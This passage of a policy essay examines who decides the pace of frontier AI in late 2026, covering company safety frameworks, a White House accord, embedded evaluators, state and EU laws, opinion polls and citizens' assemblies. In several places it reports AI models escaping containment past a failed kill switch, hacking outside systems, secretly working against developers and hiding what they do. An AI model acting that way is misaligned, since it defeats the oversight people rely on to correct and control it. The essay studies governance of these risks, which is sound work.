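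Concentration of power is harder to prevent. Carlsmith points out that stopping all work is simpler than allowing safety research and approving new systems as they become safe. To approve a system, an international body might have to see its algorithms, and countries might find it easier to merge their work than to share secrets with rivals. The people running the merged project could then be the only ones with lawful access to superintelligence. Bostrom adds that if the rules exempt national security, AI work may move into the military, where the public can see less of it.

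Careful design can reduce this risk. One body could set the limits and another could measure compliance, inspectors could count chips without running the labs, and courts could hear appeals. The exemption for armies would be harder to remove, because the governments that wrote the treaty would have to give it up. Somebody would still have to decide when each new system was safe enough. Mowshowitz supports pacing, but he concedes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that keeping control of AI "necessarily" means letting "some group of people" choose the path.

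## Who decides the pace of AI at the end of 2026?

For now, the heads of a few American companies mostly decide how fast advanced AI is built. In the United States, a lab with enough money, chips and electricity can train a more capable model without anyone's permission. Governments can make it publish documents and report accidents, and outside evaluators can study part of what it does, but almost nobody outside the company can order it to stop.

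### Inside the companies

Each leading lab has a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities a model might develop and the safeguards the company promises to apply if it does. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, an internal group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board's safety committee can overrule them. When OpenAI restructured that October, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and a senior officer responsible for the policy.

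The companies wrote these promises and can change them. OpenAI's 2025 framework says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The companies also judge for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, checked one such judgement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic decides what that threshold means, though METR could publish its disagreement.

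### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI, Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes parts of the text, including the statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company should have four layers of control:

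1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

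The auditors check whether the controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. The accord sets no limit on how fast capabilities may advance or how much risk a company may take. A lab whose leaders were willing to accept a 5% chance of catastrophe could have excellent controls and pass its audit.

The accord also lacks a penalty and gives no outsider the power to block a model. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

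The board committee could matter most, because directors can normally dismiss a chief executive, but its power depends on who controls the board. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could replace directors who tried to stop him.

Self-policing sometimes works. Shortly before the signing, TechSpot reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most powerful models after one escaped containment and its kill switch failed. But on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes both that report and the leak of Anthropic's prospectus for investors. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out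 a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who was by then advising Trump on AI, treated it, in Basu's words, as mission accomplished.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks.

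OpenAI named four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

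The table compares Anthropic's terms with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best known.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Limited to agreed questions, for four months | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, using staff conversations only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
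| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |
| Right to explain the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power to block a model | None | None | None |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance, so an employee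 who wants to report a manager's mistake might well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap, since a lab may use its strongest model to build better AI long before customers see it. But under OpenAI's terms, Transluce will give its complete findings to the board's safety committee, so the evidence will at least reach people who can halt a release.

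The arrangement with Apollo was already in trouble by early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale told EconoTimes that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo had secured the right to explain its limitations in public (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Outsiders can therefore discount a weak assessment, but they still won't have the missing evidence.

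Over eleven weeks from August to October, METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Anyone deciding whether to slow AI down would want these estimates, and outsiders could hardly have made them without this kind of access.

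But readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim for a company worried about a race, but it would also suit one that only wanted to protect its lead. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, but the public still has to rely mainly on METR's judgement.

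### Can evaluators stay independent?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he argues, the industry captures its monitors, especially when a lot of money is involved.

Dave Karpf explains how pay could cause this. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. She would then have a reason not to upset the company. If Anthropic instead paid her as much as its own staff, she would already depend on it. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed in 2001.

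In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes the same criticism of METR, arguing that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that under the rules for accountants, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

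METR handles payment well. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts access and free use of models but no compensation for its risk assessments. OpenAI's rules for its assessors also include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which address Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to be hired.

METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but said Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish such criticism. But the review is stronger evidence of METR's honesty than of its power, since Anthropic could have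 ignored it.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to defend. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, the company wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, which is accurate because Accenture can't overrule it.

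The Enron example supports Karpf's argument less than it seems to. The law required Enron to hire an auditor, so the audits had state backing, but Enron chose and paid its auditor, Andersen, and in 2000 paid it more for consulting than for auditing. In 2002 Congress created a body to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A law that only required AI labs to hire evaluators could repeat the earlier mistake. A better law would protect evaluators' access, have someone other than the labs choose and pay them, and give an agency the power to act on their findings. Amodei's later proposals for legislation include licensed testers and a government power to block models.

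### What the law requires

Laws already in force do much less than that. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require transparency, while the European Union's AI Act also gives officials power over models sold in Europe.

| Law | In force | What the largest developers must do | Largest fine | Can officials block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | No |
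| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a similar framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models, with enforcement since August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, on the European market |

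SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. A $1 million fine also matters little to a large lab. The lab in the earlier example earned an extra $20 billion by launching six months sooner, and the fine would be 0.005% of that gain. The RAISE Act originally went further and would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments dropped that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

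The EU AI Act comes closest to outside control of the pace. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the Commission can't stop a lab in California from training a model or using it for research there. Withdrawing a medical model could deprive European patients of it and leave much of the extinction risk in place, because a system that escaped in San Francisco could harm Europeans too. The threat of losing European customers might still make a company more careful everywhere.

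The US government mainly offers help. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). Companies can decline the review and still release their models.

None of these laws requires a regulator to weigh cures against catastrophic risk. California and New York ask companies to explain how they manage the risk, but no official has to decide whether the benefits justify it. The Commission must act proportionately under general EU law, so it could consider what patients would lose if it withdrew a model. But the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to estimate how many lives a model might save or how many people might die because of a delay. Drug regulators have to weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks before it goes on sale. Patients who think an AI company is moving too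 slowly or too fast have no equivalent official to petition.

No international body sets the pace of AI. The United States and China agreed in September to discuss AI and set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. A warning after an incident could prevent a misunderstanding between the two governments, but it wouldn't slow either country's labs.

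### Is this rule by experts?

The present system gives little reason to fear that a panel of cautious scientists is withholding cures. Expert evaluators can't limit the speed of AI development or refuse a licence. Their influence comes from what they publish, and NPR reports that METR's November findings have already prompted calls for new regulation. OpenAI's safety committee comes closest to expert control because it can halt a release, but its authority covers only one company, and its members are part of that company's governing structure.

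The charge of rule by a small group fits the executives much better, since they have money at stake and no public mandate. Their defenders can fairly say that the default has some democratic backing, because voters chose Trump, who has promised not to "stifle" the technology and has openly left this power with the companies. But Congress has never voted on how much extinction risk the companies may impose, and the accord contains no provision for them to disclose how much they are willing to accept.

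Companies therefore decide the pace themselves, while outside experts watch part of what they do and a few laws require openness. Suppose an evaluator concludes next month that a new model has a 1% chance of killing everyone but would bring cures a year sooner. On the earlier estimates, launching it would save about 6 million lives and cause 80 million expected deaths. The evaluator could tell the company and, if it didn't redact her evidence, the public, but the chief executive could still launch the model in the United States the next day.

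## Could the public decide, or hold the experts to account?

An evaluator who found a 1% chance of extinction could only pass on a warning, but voters could elect people who would act on it. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. They also want the cures it might bring, and the main polls haven't measured how much risk they would accept to get those cures sooner.

### What people tell pollsters

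In late September 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had reported a similar overall figure, 63%, so the result seems solid.

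Many people also oppose superintelligence itself. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. The poll described superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 58% opposed companies building it. But few voters treat the danger as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Some of the 27% may think nobody can do anything about it, and others may not believe their answer firmly enough to act on it.

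Hopes for cures are just as common. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed almost 52,000 Americans, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose any other hope. In a separate question about what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 27% put slowing it down for safety in their top three.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closest to comparing cures with extinction risk directly. The firm surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, and 83% called curing diseases a good reason to build AI that matches human experts. For superhuman AI, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build it, and 66% called possible extinction a good reason not to.

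Respondents rated each reason separately, so they could call both good. And 23% called extinction a bad reason not to build superhuman AI. It is hard to believe that so many adults don't mind humanity dying out, so some were probably confused by the double negative, and others may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter. A better question would make people choose between the two, for example by asking whether they would accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies if it brought cures for most cancers a year sooner.

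People's answers also depend on which alternatives they hear. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters from online panels to choose between several pairs of policies. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
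| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Supporters of a ban can truthfully quote the 63%, and opponents the 21%. The two figures are consistent, since voters as a group prefer standards to a ban and a ban to no rules. But 82% of the same voters agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. That is close to the ban that only 21% chose when they could have standards instead. If no lab can yet show such control, strict standards would have much the same effect as a temporary ban, which most respondents probably hadn't considered.

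The AI Policy Institute's poll also found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. That isn't what one would expect from Bostrom's model, in which old people have the most reason to hurry. Older people may be thinking of their grandchildren, or may not expect the cures to reach them in time. Either way, a panel that chose speed for the sake of old people couldn't assume that they wanted it.

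Many Americans seem willing to let experts help decide. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, compared with 20% for the federal government and 15% for AI companies. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison poll (2026), people wanted policy debates to focus 57% on science and 42% on the public's values. Dahl could accept giving experts this role, provided people can take the power back. But trusting experts in general doesn't settle which ones to choose, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports little agreement among voters about who should regulate AI.

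### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, would give both scientists and the public a veto. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be built "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays the organisers' figure of 64% public agreement, from the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey. That figure combines two groups. About 30% of adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which leaves roughly 34% who would allow it once someone had proved it safe. Both groups would support a prohibition today but disagree about whether to lift it.

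The statement doesn't name anyone to certify either condition. A government could survey AI researchers, ask a national academy, or set up an international panel like the one that reviews climate science. Whoever did it would need to decide what percentage of agreement counts as "broad", because a field that includes both Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy won't be unanimous. They would also need to decide what level of risk counts as "safely", because scientists could reach a consensus that the chance of extinction was 1%, which would mean 80 million expected deaths.

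Public support is even harder to confirm. A poll is cheap, but whoever writes the question could largely determine the result. A referendum would give a clearer answer, though only for one country. An elected legislature could vote, but Labow reports that 39% of Americans trust neither party to handle AI well.

Like the rule that all five labs must agree, giving both scientists and the public a veto makes a disastrous approval less likely and a needless delay more likely. If each group still errs 20% of the time, independently of the other, both would approve a dangerous system only 4% of the time (0.2²), but at least one would reject a safe system 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). In practice the public would often follow the scientists, so both figures would be closer to 20%.

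If scientists and the public disagree, the ban continues. Scientists might be satisfied while the public remained frightened, as happened in many countries with genetically modified food. Patients would then wait for cures because of a danger the experts no longer believed in. Or the public might demand the cures while scientists still saw a serious risk. Keeping the ban makes more sense in that case, because public demand doesn't make a system safe.

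The scientists would judge only safety, so the benefits of superintelligence would affect the decision only through public support. Supporters can reply that the ban leaves other AI tools alone, and that the statement itself predicts such tools will bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". Whether those tools would be enough for patients depends on the extent to which medicine needs the more general systems. The proposal would be fairer to patients if scientists and the public both had to review the ban on fixed dates and publish their reasons for keeping it.

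### Assemblies chosen by lot

Polls mostly record what people think before they have studied a subject. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them time and evidence, and ask for recommendations.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing to commit four days. A weighted lottery picked 40 of them to match the population as closely as possible on age, sex, education and politics. They heard from an AI professor, two members of parliament and a speaker from a technology policy group, then drafted 20 proposals and voted on the final versions. The proposals included a federal AI office, a label for human-made work and a tax on companies whose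 AI destroys jobs.

The members left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a similar effect in a controlled experiment, where people became more supportive of AI after learning about specific uses of it in official decisions. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, also cites earlier evidence that deliberation can make people more optimistic about AI.

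An informed public might not want advanced AI built quickly. These participants mostly learned about everyday uses, where knowledge tends to reassure people. But in the Bryson Gillette survey, 79% of the adults who knew the most about what AI can do called the risk of extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew the least.

None of the 20 Swiss proposals would limit how fast companies build more capable AI, although 63% of respondents to the initial questionnaire were very worried about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. Other assemblies have had narrower subjects. In spring 2026, 29 residents of Snohomish County, near Seattle, spent about 40 hours on how their county government should use AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. So there is little evidence of how an assembly would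 weigh cures against the risk of extinction.

Nobody had to act on the Swiss proposals, which the organisers call a "working basis" for further discussion. Assemblies can have more influence when politicians commit to responding. Ireland's assembly on abortion led to a 2018 referendum that changed the constitution. An Irish parliamentary committee has now recommended an assembly on AI (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*).

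Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang want an assembly to set the pace of AI. Landemore has long argued that a randomly chosen group can reason well because its members think differently from one another. They also don't need donors or re-election. An article in Fortune (2023) proposes a global assembly to agree on the boundaries of AI and local assemblies to turn them into detailed policies. It cites the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined four panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens with an online platform that had five million visitors.

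### Could an assembly do this job?

Forty amateurs couldn't learn enough about AI in four days to judge whether a safety test is sound, but they could settle the questions of value that experts can't, such as how much extra risk a year of earlier cures is worth. Xiyue (2026), who is sympathetic to citizens' assemblies, points out in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that supporting public deliberation in general doesn't show which questions suit an assembly.

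A small panel can also get the public's view wrong by chance. If 55% of people would favour a delay after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 41 would still vote against it about 26% of the time. The chance falls to about 8% with 201 members and below 0.1% with 1,001. A decision that affects everyone alive therefore needs a much larger assembly than the Swiss one, or several that meet separately.

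Organisers have a lot of influence because they choose the speakers and the questions. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university, ran the Swiss assembly, and one of the centre's professors gave the main introduction. The members later recommended secure funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of where it should go. That recommendation may well have been right, and the members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but skilfully steered members would also give a high rating. Meta has helped run a public forum on chatbots with Stanford researchers (Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*), which raises the same problem because Meta sells the product under discussion. An assembly on the pace of AI should let opposing sides choose equal numbers of speakers, and let members call their own, as the Cambridge residents could in 1976.

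Assemblies are also too slow for a decision about a model that is ready for release. One in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia met on eight days over more than two months (Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*), and organisers had to find its 78 members first. But an assembly could settle general principles in advance, and a permanent one could revise them each year. A report described in University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly for Britain.

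A national assembly leaves out most of the people at risk. In a global assembly of 100 chosen in proportion to population, about four members would be American, 17 Chinese and 18 Indian. If Jones is right that poorer people have more reason to gamble, that assembly might prefer a faster pace than an American one. But the American and Chinese governments would have no duty to obey it. American voters are divided even on coordinating AI rules with other countries, with 51% in favor and 49% preferring to act alone in a May 2026 Fox News poll.

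Future people can't take part. Organisers could ask some members to speak for them, as the Japanese town of Yahaba did when it asked residents to plan as if they were living in 2060. But future people would still have no vote, and the members would have to guess what future people would want. Elected legislatures and expert panels have the same problem.

### Keeping the experts accountable

Assemblies and legislatures can set the goals, but somebody still has to test the models. dw2 (2026), in *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*, proposes that institutions with this kind of power publish the assumptions and value judgements behind their decisions, protect dissent, make predictions and let people appeal. This checklist has no legal force, so a legislature would have to turn it into duties.

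The legislature would itself have to decide whom to count, how much added risk of extinction is too much, and what to do when estimates differ. Politicians would hate this, because opponents would attack any limit above zero, and a limit of zero would forbid almost everything. Setting a limit is possible, though. In 1986 American nuclear regulators decided that living near a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a person's risk of dying suddenly in an accident. But those regulators were appointed, which suggests that elected officials might easily leave the choice of limit to experts again.

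Patients who would lose from a delay need someone to argue for them, since most can't campaign as the AIDS activists did. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) gives as one reason for speed that people alive now want progress to come soon enough to benefit them. Many American states pay a consumer advocate to oppose electricity companies' requests to raise prices. An advocate for patients could similarly challenge every proposed delay, with access to the evidence and no money from the labs.

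Courts would be better at checking the procedure than the science. A judge can determine whether officials followed the legislature's rule, disclosed their evidence and answered the patients' advocate, even though she can't tell whether a risk is 0.1% or 1%. She would have to rule within weeks, because a victory after two years would come too late for someone who was ill when the case began.

The legislature could also score the experts' forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast. Lower scores are better. An expert who gave an 80% chance to something that happened scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Scores can identify an expert who keeps misjudging what the next model will do. But the 2022 tournament suggested that they can't establish whose estimate of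 extinction risk is right.

### Working through a six-month delay

Suppose a lab wants to release a model that helps researchers choose targets for new drugs. Evaluators have found that the model sometimes hides what it is doing, and an agency proposes a six-month delay while the lab fixes this. The figures in this example are invented, except for the earlier estimate of deaths from delay.

The legislature has already required the agency to count everyone alive equally and leave out people not yet born. If only one option does more good than harm on every team's estimate, the agency must choose it.

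The patients' advocate starts from the estimate that delaying all advanced AI by six months would cause about 3 million deaths. Here only one model would be delayed, and researchers would still have older ones, so she puts the deaths at 300,000. She also proposes letting approved drug researchers use the model under supervision during the delay, which would reduce the deaths to 100,000. Limited access has some precedent, since Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected partners in April 2026 so that they could find and fix weaknesses in software.

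Three teams then separately estimate how much the delay would reduce the chance of extinction. They agree that supervised access would keep 90% of the safety benefit. The table shows the expected lives saved, minus the deaths the delay would cause.

| Team | Reduction in extinction risk from a full delay | Full delay | Delay with supervised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.002 percentage points | −140,000 | 44,000 |
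| Moderate | 0.02 percentage points | 1.3 million | 1.34 million |
| Worried | 0.3 percentage points | 23.7 million | 21.5 million |

Supervised access does more good than harm on all three estimates, while a full delay does harm if the sceptics are right, so the agency has to choose supervised access. If the legislature had told it to choose the option with the best average instead, it would have chosen the full delay, which saves an average of 8.3 million lives, compared with 7.6 million for supervised access. Almost all of that 8.3 million comes from the worried team's estimate. The choice between these rules is not a scientific question, so the legislature should make it before anyone knows which side it will help.

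Counting future people would also change the result. If there were ten future people for each person alive, even the sceptical team's estimate would make a full delay better than none, because 0.002% of 88 billion people is almost 1.8 million.

The agency publishes all three estimates, along with the advocate's objections and a dissent from the worried team, which thinks supervised access will lead to 2.2 million more expected deaths than a full delay. The lab can ask a court to check that the agency followed the rules. The order lapses after six months unless the agency shows that more time would reduce the risk enough to justify the further deaths. Each team also forecasts what people will learn by then, such as whether the lab will fix the fault and how many promising drug targets the supervised researchers will find. The legislature can consider how accurate these forecasts were when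 it next appoints the teams.

If the model has to wait for the review, each month of waiting would cause about 50,000 deaths on the advocate's figures, so a three-month review would do half as much harm as the full six-month delay. The agency should therefore start the review while the lab is still training the model. The order also has to cover the lab's own use of the model, or the lab could use it during the six months to build a more dangerous successor.

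But holding back the first model would protect almost nobody if another lab released an equally capable one with the same fault in the third month. The agency could extend the order to an American lab, but it would need an agreement with Beijing to cover a Chinese one.
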